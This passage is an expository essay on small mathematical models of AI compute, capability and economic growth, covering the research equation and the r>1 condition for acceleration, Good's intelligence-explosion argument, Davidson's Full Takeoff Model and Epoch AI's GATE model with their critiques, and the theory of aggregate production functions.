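# Aggregation and structural assumptions in models of AI compute and capability growth

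## How a model with a few stocks and feedback loops works

Many forecasts of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve, and how it will affect economic growth, come from small mathematical models. A typical model has fewer than ten variables, linked by a few equations. One variable represents all the chips that AI companies own, another represents everything their researchers know about building AI systems, a third represents the researchers themselves, and perhaps a fourth represents the output of the whole economy. Economists took most of the equations from growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why countries grow richer over decades, though the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that computer scientists were writing similar models as early as 1985.

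Forecasters want such a model to estimate the amount of compute (the processing power available for building and running AI), the capability of AI systems, economic output, and the date at which any of these passes a given threshold. The date usually gets the most attention. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) ran a simulation in which AI took over all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. A result like this depends on a few choices about the equations, which are easiest to see in a model small enough to solve by hand.

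### Stocks, flows and one loop

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the chips installed in a company's data centres. A flow is the rate at which a stock changes, such as the number of chips that arrive each month. The set of known techniques for training AI systems is also a stock, and research is the flow that adds to it. A feedback loop exists wherever the size of a stock affects its own flow, directly or through other variables.

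Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 copies of an AI system that does research. Someone finds an algorithm that needs half the computation for work of the same quality, so the same chips can now run 2,000 copies. Those copies look for the next improvement, and if they find one that halves the computation again, the chips can run 4,000. If progress kept speeding up this way while physical compute and human labour stayed fixed, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Whether progress speeds up depends on how long each halving takes. The 2,000 copies may need longer to find the second halving than the 1,000 needed to find the first, because the easy improvements are gone.

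### Elasticities and production functions

To work out how long each round takes, a modeller needs to know how strongly one variable responds to another. The usual measure is elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If 1 per cent more researchers make progress 0.5 per cent faster, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 over a larger change, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as fast.

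Whether it does stay the same depends on the production function, the rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. In the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = X^a × Z^(1−a), the elasticities are a and 1−a however much of each input there is. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function is more general:

Y = [a × X^ρ + (1−a) × Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

The "constant elasticity" in its name is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0, the two work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. The table shows output as X grows from 1, with Z fixed at 1 and a set to one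 half.

| σ | X rises tenfold | X rises a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |
| perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 501 |

With σ at 0.5, output can never more than double, however large X becomes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in AI research that behaves the same way. Training a system requires compute for two processes, and AI helps to improve only one of them. If each process starts with half the compute, making one of them ten times more efficient cuts total compute from 1 to 0.55, and making it a thousand times more efficient cuts the total to about 0.5. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the improving process's efficiency starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 once that process is ten times more efficient. So an elasticity measured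 today may be a poor guide to the elasticity after fast progress.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put the current economy-wide elasticity of substitution between capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labour at no more than 1. Much of their review examines what happens if AI raises it above 1.

### The research equation

The equation at the centre of most of these models comes from the economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Write S for the level of technology (here, software for AI) and E for research effort. Then

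dS/dt = c × E^λ × S^(1−β).

The left side is the pace of progress, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Ord notes that these two problems are traditionally called "stepping on toes" and "fishing out".

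Earlier growth models had in effect set β to zero, which made the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. Under that assumption, a growing population should have brought ever faster growth in income per person, but this did not fit the record of the industrialised countries. Jones corrected the problem by allowing β to be above zero. Technology can then grow at a steady percentage rate only while research effort keeps growing, and in the long run it grows λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio, called the return to research, r, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If r is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 2 per cent a year, technology grows by 1 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

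The effect of β on the growth of S is clearest when research effort is constant and every other constant is 1, so that dS/dt = S^(1−β). If S starts at 1, the solution is S = (1 + βt)^(1/β), or e^t when β is zero.

| Time t | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

At t = 0.5 the three paths lie within about 14 per cent of one another and would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. By t = 2 they have diverged widely. With β at 0.5, a larger stock of knowledge still speeds up discovery, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate from falling. With β at zero, the growth rate is constant. With β at −0.5, it rises, and S reaches infinity at a definite date, which economists call explosive growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally.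 Something the equation leaves out must limit growth before that date, but the equation is still useful if it fits well for a large stretch of progress before then.

### Why the loop needs r above 1

In Jones's economy, research effort grows because the human population does. Full automation of research removes that limit. If all researchers are AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips, and software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many of them run, then E is proportional to S. Putting that into the research equation gives

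dS/dt = constant × S^(1+λ−β).

This is the worked example again with β−λ in place of β. When λ is smaller than β, progress follows the slow column of the table; when the two are equal, growth is exponential; when λ is larger, progress accelerates until the model breaks. The condition for acceleration is therefore λ > β, or r > 1. (Readers of Ord should note that he uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. The threshold is 1 under either definition, though the numbers differ otherwise.)

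A numerical example illustrates the condition. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r is 2. One doubling of the AI workforce, sustained long enough, produces two doublings of software, which produce two more doublings of the workforce, and so on. Each doubling of S takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only about 3.4 times as long as the first. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before.

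The assumption that E rises in step with S is safest when S means the efficiency of running a finished system, since a system that needs less compute can run as more copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make the same assumption for software that produces smarter systems rather than more efficient ones, but call it potentially questionable because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth.

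A large burst of progress is possible even when r is below 1. Suppose automation multiplies the research workforce by 1,000 overnight, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1. Progress becomes about 32 times faster on the first day. The growth rate then declines because r is 0.5, but by the time it returns to its old level, software has become 1,000 times better. The same improvement would have taken more than three times as long at the old growth rate. Chan and colleagues note that an r above 1 must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits.

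### Good's argument

The idea that self-improving machines must improve at a runaway pace is older than any of these equations. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

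The premises imply only that each machine can build a better successor. They don't specify how much better it will be or how long the work will take. If the first successor is 10 per cent better than its maker, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, every machine builds a better one, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the original machine. Even if improvement has no ceiling, growth may slow down, as it does in the research equation when r is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good, arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck somewhere in the loop can prevent the explosion even after AI has automated all of the research. Looking at the whole economy, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that machines able to produce everything, including more machines, would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating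 research alone might not.

Good could reply that the research equation with E proportional to S describes a growing number of equally clever researchers, whereas his argument was about machines that get cleverer. Ord suggests that the efficiency model is better described as a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since at every point the AI could work on its own intelligence as well as on its running costs. That could make the loop stronger than the simple model implies. But this doesn't justify Good's word "unquestionably", because the strength of the loop still has to be measured.

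### Adding up the loops

Most models have more than one path from technology back to research. Cunningham and colleagues draw each model as a diagram with an elasticity on each arrow. To determine whether growth accelerates, they multiply the elasticities along each loop, add the products over all the loops, and compare the sum with 1. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the flow divided by the stock, so it rises only if a 1 per cent larger stock brings a flow more than 1 per cent larger.

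The baseline model has two loops. Better algorithms change the pace of research directly, by making the next discovery harder or easier. They also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems speed up research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent better algorithms directly raise the pace of research by 0.4 per cent (the direct elasticity) and raise capability by 1.5 per cent, and that 1 per cent more capability raises the pace of research by 0.3 per cent. The sum is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. This is below 1, so progress slows unless something outside the loops keeps pushing it. If AI systems become more useful in research and the 0.3 rises to 0.5, the sum is 1.15 and the acceleration sustains itself.

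The r > 1 condition is a case of the same rule. In the fully automated model, the direct loop has strength 1−β and the loop through AI labour has strength 1 × λ, so their sum, 1−β+λ, exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. The sum describes only the present moment, because the elasticities can change. Scarce chips, staff or data reduce it by weakening one of the arrows. The simple sum works only when a single stock accumulates. When chips or data also accumulate, the test needs a matrix of elasticities, though the threshold is still 1.

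### Three ways for a forecast to go wrong

A forecaster can use the right equation with the wrong parameter value. With λ = 1, raising β from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers r only from 1.11 to 0.91. If both versions of the automated loop start at S = 1 with the same constant, S is 9.3 in the first and 6.2 in the second at t = 2. At t = 10, S has reached infinity in the first and about 1,000 in the second. Better measurement would correct this kind of error, but r is still uncertain. Two of the three uncertainty ranges that Chan and colleagues cite for it include values both below and above 1.

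Better measurement helps much less if the equation has the wrong form. In the research equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a fixed date. Ord shows that this happens because the equation raises S to a power. If the pace of progress is S × log S instead, S still grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. This form could arise if AI researchers benefited weakly from one another's work, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. Ord concedes that this is a narrow case, which would fail if ideas became even slightly harder to find. His broader point is harder to dismiss. Unless the power form is guaranteed, returns observed over a finite period cannot establish whether a process will reach infinity.

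The third error is to leave out a variable or to give two different things the same name. The research equation has no variable for the time an improvement takes to reach the systems that do the research. Ord calls this the generation time and proves that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. In the explosive column of the worked example (β = −0.5), S becomes infinite at t = 2. If improvements take effect only at the end of each half unit of time, S is 8.8 at that point. It passes 4,000 by t = 4, so growth is still very fast, but the model no longer predicts a date when S becomes infinite. Some delay is certain in practice, since Chan and colleagues report that a single large training run can take three months or more.

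Errors from merging variables are harder to notice. To apply their model to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and the compute used for experiments into one quantity, research effort. This lets them use the history of human research to predict what AI research will do, but it assumes that all three act on the existing stock of knowledge in the same way. They also examine splitting AI capability into the narrow skills that improve algorithms and the broad skills that the rest of the economy pays for. Only the narrow skills are part of the feedback loop, so algorithmic progress can accelerate while economic output does not. Measuring every elasticity in the loop correctly would therefore not be enough to forecast economic growth.

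## Two whole-economy models: the Full Takeoff Model and GATE

The feedback loops described so far mostly run from AI research back to AI research. Whole-economy models add a longer loop, in which AI systems take over some of the world's work, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research, which lead to better AI systems. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used one such model, the Full Takeoff Model, for his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Staff at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, wrote the code. Two years later Epoch AI published its own model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) set out its equations in *GATE*.

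The two models convert compute into automation in much the same way, but their projections for the next few years differ. Most of the difference comes from how each model sets global investment, a modeling choice that has little to do with AI.

### From money to automation in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson asks how long it would take to go from AI that can do a significant part of people's work to AI that can do nearly all of it. He counts only cognitive tasks, which include anything a person could do remotely and the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so "20 per cent of tasks" means tasks that accounted for 20 per cent of the pay. AI "can readily perform" a task if firms could profitably adapt their work to use AI for that task within a year. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is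 AI that can readily perform almost all cognitive tasks.

The loop starts with spending, which follows a rule. The share of world output that goes to AI grows at an assumed rate, speeds up once AI has shown its economic value, and stops at a ceiling. Part of the money pays for the largest training run, whose size is

effective compute = money spent × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

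Effective compute is the product of the three terms, so their growth factors also multiply. If spending triples in a year while hardware and algorithms each become twice as good, effective compute rises twelvefold.

Two parameters then determine what share of tasks AI can do. One is the effective compute needed to train AGI, for which Davidson's median is 10^36 operations. The other is the effective-compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks. As training runs cross this gap, the share rises gradually from 20 to 100 per cent.

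A capable system replaces few workers if there are not enough chips to run it. Davidson gives the example of an AI that can do half of all cognitive tasks in a world with only enough computing power to run one copy. He therefore also tracks the number of copies, and calls a task fully automated only when AI could replace everyone doing it. The number of copies this takes rises when workers displaced from other tasks move into the task. For example, if AI writes the world's emails and the people who used to write them take up programming, more copies are needed to replace all the programmers.

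Human and AI workers then combine with physical capital to produce output. Capital is a bottleneck, so with capital and technology fixed, even an infinite amount of cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold. A CES function with equal weights on capital and labour has a ceiling of exactly fourfold when σ is two thirds. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might therefore raise GDP by much less than a factor of ten.

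AI also does research, which closes the shorter loop. It adds to the effort term E in the research equation, which applies separately to hardware and software. Davidson's estimate of the return r for hardware, which Erdil and colleagues reuse in GATE, is about 5.2, with a range from 4.3 to 7.1. Better hardware and algorithms let the same money buy a larger training run next time. Higher output also makes any given share of output worth more.

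### Why the answer is about three years

The central estimate for the time from 20 per cent to 100 per cent automation is about three years. It can be read as the gap between the effective compute needed for each level, in orders of magnitude, divided by the rate at which effective compute grows. If the gap is a factor of 10,000, crossing it in three years requires the effective compute of the largest training run to grow about 22-fold a year. At that rate, a gap of 100 would take a year and a half, and a gap of a million four and a half years. The three-year estimate is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of the gap, which concerns systems that nobody has built.

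The speed also depends on the gap. A wide gap gives partly capable systems more time to speed up research and attract money before AGI arrives. Davidson points out that, for a fixed AGI requirement, a faster takeoff means AGI comes later, because the earlier systems have done less to accelerate development. Raising the requirement without changing the gap delays both ends of the interval.

Davidson is even less certain about the economy. One of his measures is the ratio between the times taken by successive doublings of world GDP. If one doubling takes eight years and the next takes two, the ratio is 4, which he counts as a fast takeoff. Every doubling since 1913 has had a ratio below 2. His best guess is that the transition will include a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, and that later ratios will settle slightly below 2. But he puts the probability of a ratio above 8 at more than 20 per cent,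 and also finds it plausible that every ratio will stay below 2.

Davidson considers the framework more reliable for AI capability than for economic effects, because the GDP figures don't account for delays in using capable systems that regulation, safety concerns or a shortage of equipment could cause. Even with such delays, the economic change could take less time than the change in capability if later systems spread faster than earlier ones. He also concedes that there is currently no straightforward way to measure the share of tasks AI can perform.

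The capability measure also simplifies by ignoring the price of using AI for a task, on the grounds that a human brain's worth of computation already rented for about $10 an hour. Davidson acknowledges that the first system able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. Heavy demand for chips might also push their price back up, and he did not work out by how much. GATE has an explicit equation for this effect of demand on chip prices.

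### GATE's first module: buying and improving compute

GATE has three modules, which cover compute, automation and the economy. In the first, effective compute C is the stock of chips, measured in operations a year, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency S. It changes according to

dC/dt = C × (dS/dt)/S − δC + I × H × S,

where I is the value of new chips in dollars, H is the computation a dollar buys, and δ is the rate at which chips wear out, about 30 per cent a year. Better algorithms raise the output of every chip already installed, which is why the first term contains the whole of C. Better hardware helps only through the last term, because it affects only new chips.

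H and S improve through the research equation, except that Erdil and colleagues measure research effort in dollars, without separating human researchers from AI ones. Their evidence for software, much of it from computer chess, gives λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32 when effort means human labour, so the return r is 1.25. They then multiply λ by 0.35 because doubling a research budget does not double research labour, which lowers r to 0.44. The same evidence therefore gives a return above 1 when effort is measured in labour and below 1 when it is measured in dollars, and the threshold for a fully automated loop applies to a different quantity from GATE's dollar-based value.

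Hardware and algorithms each have a maximum efficiency, which holds compute back because progress slows as they approach it. The maximum for algorithms is very uncertain, with a range from 50 times to 100 million times today's efficiency.

Buying chips quickly also costs more. Fabs (chip factories) take about two years to build, and the specialised equipment inside them is hard to produce in a hurry, so Erdil and colleagues let the cost of chips rise steeply with the speed of expansion. Their default values give these multiples of the normal price:

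| New chips in one year, as a share of the existing stock | Average cost relative to the normal price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

For ordinary capital, adding as much as the whole existing stock in one year costs only 1.5 times the normal price. The exponent used to calculate the table is an assumption. Erdil and colleagues argue that chip supply must respond less easily than other investment, but they do not directly measure how much less.

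The last limit is waste heat. GATE caps usable computation at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, which is what the best possible chips of the present kind could do with 1 per cent of the energy the Earth radiates. The cap takes effect gradually, so if the capacity of the chip stock equalled the limit, only half of it would be usable. The cap is 20 billion times the computation available for running AI at the start of the simulation, so it has no effect on the first years of the forecast. Erdil and colleagues leave electricity supply to later versions, although it could matter much sooner.

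### GATE's second module: turning compute into workers

The automation curve follows Davidson's approach. AI can do 10 per cent of tasks until effective compute reaches roughly 3 × 10^30 operations. Each tenfold increase after that adds about 15 percentage points, up to full automation at about 3 × 10^36. These are tasks in the whole economy, whereas Davidson counts only cognitive tasks.

A system can also move along the curve by computing for longer on each problem, which lets it do some tasks that would otherwise need a larger training run. By default, using 100 times more computation while running substitutes for 10 times more in training, and running computation can be increased by up to 100,000 times. At that limit, a training run of about 10^34 operations is enough to automate everything, though the hardest tasks then need 100,000 times as much computation to run as they would on a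 system from the larger training run.

GATE also counts "digital workers", the number of people whose work a given amount of computation can replace. One digital worker needs at least 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. Erdil and colleagues start with 10^28 operations a year for running AI. If AI could already do the hardest tasks, this would support only 10,000 digital workers on them, compared with a labour force of 3.6 billion. A large effect on output therefore requires many more chips and better algorithms, as well as more capable systems.

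### GATE's third module: production and the planner

Output depends on labour tasks, L, and physical capital, K:

Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35, where L = [average of (work done on each task)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The technology level A stays constant. The exponent ρ is −0.65, which gives an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, so tasks are complements and the tasks AI cannot yet do limit output. If AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantity and capital is fixed, output can at most double if displaced workers leave the labour force. It can rise up to 3.1-fold if they all move to the remaining tasks, which is the default setting. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, the limits are 10-fold and 45-fold, and they disappear once AI can do every task.

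One imaginary person, whom economists call a social planner, makes all the decisions. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, and divides compute between training and running AI. The planner aims to maximise the well-being people get from consumption over the whole future, discounting later well-being at 5 per cent a year, and knows in advance exactly how much compute each task will need. A computer searches for the best plan over a horizon of about 160 years, starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it.

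Erdil and colleagues chose a planner to avoid guessing how the market for AI will be organised. They argue that the result may still be a reasonable forecast if the important markets are competitive. They offer three ways to make the forecast less optimistic. One makes the planner undervalue research, as a firm would if competitors captured most of the benefit. Another makes the planner unsure whether automation will continue or stall at some level. The third keeps displaced workers from changing tasks.

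### What GATE projects

When Epoch AI announced *GATE* (2025), it reported that the model's world economy grows during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent a year, or 6 to 60 per cent. Spending on compute could exceed 10 per cent of world GDP, about 50 times its level when the model was announced. Even on conservative assumptions, the economy accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The gains in growth arrive over roughly one decade.

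The default run also has world output growing by 23 per cent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call this extremely unlikely, although both of them worked on the model. They find that growth can exceed 20 per cent when AI is able to do only 30 per cent of tasks, while growth above 30 per cent requires 50 to 70 per cent. (They call anything above 30 per cent "explosive", which is a looser meaning than growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date.)

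With all three of the less optimistic settings switched on together, growth in GATE still reached 12 per cent a year once AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, and passed 30 per cent around full automation. The settings were fairly severe, since the planner believed research was a tenth as productive as it really was and saw a 50 per cent chance that automation would stop at 30 per cent of tasks. The result suggests that these obstacles aren't enough to prevent fast growth in GATE. It doesn't test the automation curve or the assumption that AI can replace people in any task, because neither changed.

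The investment figures are stranger than the growth figures. Potlogea and Ho report that the best plan puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025 alone, when OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project was among the largest commitments announced. They explain that people around the world earn about $50 trillion a year and much of that would go to AI after full automation, so the planner will pay a great deal to automate sooner. If the planner undervalues research, 2025 investment barely changes. Adding uncertainty about automation lowers it from 24 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, which is still far above anything observed.

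### Which choice drives which difference

The two models use nearly the same figure for the compute required for full automation, about 10^36 operations in one and 3 × 10^36 in the other. They differ mainly in the structure around that figure.

| Choice | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets investment | A rule that raises AI's share of output up to a ceiling | A planner who foresees the benefits |
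| How tasks combine | Cognitive work and physical capital are complements | Labour tasks are complements, and Cobb-Douglas joins labour to capital |
| What limits compute | Spending and the price of computation | Steeply rising costs, technical ceilings and waste heat |
| What is left out | Delays in adoption, the effect of demand on chip prices | Research outside AI, data, robots, market competition |

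The investment choice accounts for most of GATE's 23 per cent. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending cannot jump until there is evidence that AI is useful. GATE's planner, unlike any actual investor, knows that full automation is coming and invests in it while AI still produces little. Epoch AI's announcement describes this order, with investment first and most of the value later. The loop from output to investment therefore matters less in GATE's early years than the planner's foresight.

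The way tasks combine affects how much growth a given amount of automation produces. In the Full Takeoff Model, the fourfold ceiling holds even when AI can do all cognitive work, until capital or technology catches up. In GATE, multiplying the labour term by 1,000 with capital fixed raises output about 89-fold. GATE also treats physical tasks like any others, so AI can automate them without robots. This is one reason its growth rates rise so early, and Epoch AI cites it as a cause of the model's unrealistic predictions.

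GATE's limits on compute work in the opposite direction. A planner who paid only the normal price for chips would expand the stock even faster, so the steep costs lower the forecast. They don't lower it much in the default run, where the planner is willing to spend a quarter of world output.

The fourth difference matters most late in the process. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI systems do research themselves, so better software can directly speed up further software research. In GATE, better software speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which lets the planner spend more on research. Potlogea and Ho conclude that a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense cannot happen in GATE. Algorithmic efficiency could rise a hundredfold or more in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000 per cent.

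GATE also holds all technology outside AI constant. Erdil and colleagues explain that if this technology improved with output, growth would go to infinity for many parameter values, and a planner cannot compare plans that all lead to unlimited consumption. Using a planner therefore made it difficult to include AI's effect on research in general, the mechanism that has interested economists most. Because technology outside AI is fixed, growth in GATE levels off after full automation. Further training also has no use in the model at that point, because there are no more tasks to learn, so GATE is a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

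### Reviews of GATE

Epoch AI obtained extensive reviews of the GATE paper from the economist Ben Golub and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, who spent about three hours on the paper, praised the way GATE models how AI's earnings fund new fabs. He judged this part better than in earlier models, including Davidson's, and noted that GATE accounts for considerations they had left out.

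A more basic difficulty for economists is that ρ is fixed, so the model assumes that people and AI complement each other to the same degree at every stage of automation. But an AI system that handles routine work makes an experienced professional more valuable, and a later version may take over the professional's job. The forecast would not reflect this change, which could happen partway through the period it covers. Erdil and colleagues accept the point and expect real patterns to be more complex and to change over time. They justify the default of −0.65 with published estimates of the economy-wide elasticity of substitution, which range from 0.45 to 0.87, but these estimates describe past economies in which AI did very little of the work.

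Another objection is that GATE lets society accumulate labour, even though an instance of an AI system exists only while it runs. Chips and algorithms do accumulate, but an economist might prefer to model them as capital and ideas. Erdil and colleagues defend "labour accumulation" as a metaphor that keeps the mathematics simpler and emphasises that AI may eventually be able to do everything workers do. They expect similar predictions from a model in which AI becomes a closer substitute for people within each task. That is plausible near full automation, when the two approaches converge, but less obvious for the years before.

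### The economists' podcast

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their economics podcast about the paper, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin (2025) both put the chance of growth as fast as GATE's 2027 figure at about one in a thousand. Benzell argued that average growth on this scale has to include people who mine ore by hand and people who clean houses, and he saw no way for AI to raise their output that much within two years. Fradkin pointed to housing, clinical trials and politics. Potlogea and Ho view the figure in much the same way, so the dispute is over whether a model with such a default is still useful.

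Before reading the paper, Benzell was 90 per cent confident that a model like this would be useful for planning. The first of the hosts' two main complaints was that the curve from compute to automation has little justification, though everything else in the model depends on it. (They describe the curve as S-shaped, but in the paper it is flat, then a straight line on a logarithmic scale, then flat again.) Fradkin thought that the modellers had spent too much effort on the details of chips and algorithms and too little on this step. Erdil and colleagues defend the general approach with evidence that AI performance improves predictably with compute, and they let users replace the curve with any other. But that evidence covers performance on benchmarks and similar measures, not how many jobs could be automated after a given improvement.

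The hosts' other complaint was that GATE uses the same elasticity for every pair of tasks. Benzell wondered how anyone would estimate the elasticity of substitution between trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Fradkin used the podcast's transcript as an example. Software now writes almost all of it, but without the software the hosts would probably go without one, so automating this task added little to what they produce. Fradkin acknowledged that macroeconomists make the same simplification all the time, but he thought it mattered more in GATE because the forecast depends on which tasks AI does first and how essential they are to the rest of production.

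Benzell also made fun of the assumption that AI has already automated 10 per cent of jobs, saying that he had no idea where the number came from. Erdil and colleagues give two sources for it. Computing had grown to about 0.1 per cent of world output by the 2000s, which corresponds to 10 per cent of tasks in GATE's equations, and a study of the United States found that the task content of production changed by about 10 per cent between 1987 and 2017. The first uses GATE to set one of its own inputs, and the second covers automation of every kind, so neither measures what AI does today.

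### Missing frictions, and the modellers' defence

*On not feeling the AGI*, a commentary otherwise sympathetic to taking AI's potential seriously, objects that GATE ignores regulatory, legal and social obstacles. It argues that these obstacles decide what will happen if there is no runaway takeoff, the case in which the model should be most useful. Epoch AI's documentation for GATE partly answers this objection by describing the outputs as forecasts conditional on the chosen assumptions, not as Epoch AI's own expectations. It recommends using the model to study general patterns and describes the numbers as considerably less reliable. It also warns that the model's search for the best plan sometimes fails, so a surprising result may be a computing error.

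Potlogea and Ho defend GATE more boldly. They note that sceptics think it includes too few obstacles to growth, while some AI researchers think it is too conservative because it leaves out a software explosion and technological progress outside AI. They also worry that a modeller who keeps adding obstacles until the forecast looks normal has only built in the desired answer. Because a range of settings still gives fast growth, they conclude that it is hard to justify either confident scepticism or confidence that explosive growth will come.

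It is reasonable to worry about adding obstacles until the result looks right. Having critics on both sides is weaker evidence, because omissions in opposite directions may differ in size. The assumptions that the planner has perfect foresight and that workers need no robots affect the forecast for 2027, whereas technological progress outside AI has its largest effect later.

The gap between $25 trillion and actual investment is also hard to interpret. Potlogea and Ho treat it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but acknowledge that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Because the model has never matched observed investment, the gap is weak evidence of underinvestment until such errors are ruled out.

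### A review of Davidson's report

*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, published on the forum LessWrong, presents five independent arguments for dates later than Davidson's median. It accepts the central loop, in which investment, automation and research progress build on one another.

Davidson treats the date of AGI and the length of takeoff as separate quantities, so a later date would not in itself contradict the three-year result. In his framework, a later AGI can even go with a shorter takeoff. An argument for later dates changes the three-year result only if it also implies a wider gap between 20 and 100 per cent automation, or slower growth in effective compute while training runs are crossing that gap. A shortage that ends before AI reaches 20 per cent would delay the start of takeoff but leave its length almost unchanged.

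## When many things can be treated as one: the general criticism of aggregation

GATE puts all the world's work into one labour term and all its machines and buildings into one capital term. Economists have simplified in this way since 1928, when Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas fitted their aggregate production function to American data and found elasticities of about 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital. Such a function relates an economy's total output to its total inputs. Felipe and McCombie (2024) recall in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"* that Douglas met such hostility that he considered giving up, and that the idea became standard only after two papers by the American economist Robert Solow in 1956 and 1957. By then other economists had begun to work out the conditions under which such totals exist.

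### The conditions for an exact total

Suppose a laboratory's output depends on old chips, new chips and engineers, and a modeller wants to combine the two kinds of chip into one quantity called compute. Wassily Leontief proved in 1947 that this works only if the rate at which new chips can replace old ones without changing output does not depend on the number of engineers, a condition economists call separability. If a new chip always does the work of three old ones, compute is the number of old chips plus three times the number of new ones. But new chips may be hard to program, so that each does the work of three old ones in a laboratory with plenty of engineers and only two in a laboratory with few, and then no single measure of compute is right for both laboratories.

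Adding up across firms is harder. Suppose two firms share eight machines and eight workers, and each firm's output is the square root of the product of its machines and workers. If each firm has four of both, total output is 8. If one has seven machines and one worker, and the other has one machine and seven workers, total output is about 5.3. André Nataf showed in 1948 that total capital and total labour determine total output, however the firms divide them, only if every firm's output is the sum of one amount that depends on its capital and another that depends on its labour. In such a firm, an extra machine would add the same output whether the firm had many workers or none.

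Franklin Fisher, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the problem easier in the 1960s by assuming that workers go wherever they produce most, while machines stay where they are. Even then, if doubling every input doubles output, capital can be added into one total only when the firms' technologies are identical, except that one firm's machines may be better than another's by a fixed multiple. A machine that is three times as good then counts as three machines. A new kind of machine that gives the same output with half the workers generally breaks this condition, and automation consists largely of such machines. Fisher's conditions for adding up different kinds of labour or output are just as strict. Every firm, whether a hospital or a shipyard, would have to hire each kind of worker, such as nurses and welders, in the same proportions and produce the same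 mix of goods.

A total can still work when these conditions fail, as long as its parts grow at the same rate. If each firm's shares of the machines and workers stay constant, output follows the totals closely, and researchers can't detect a problem in the data until those shares change.

### The quarrel over capital

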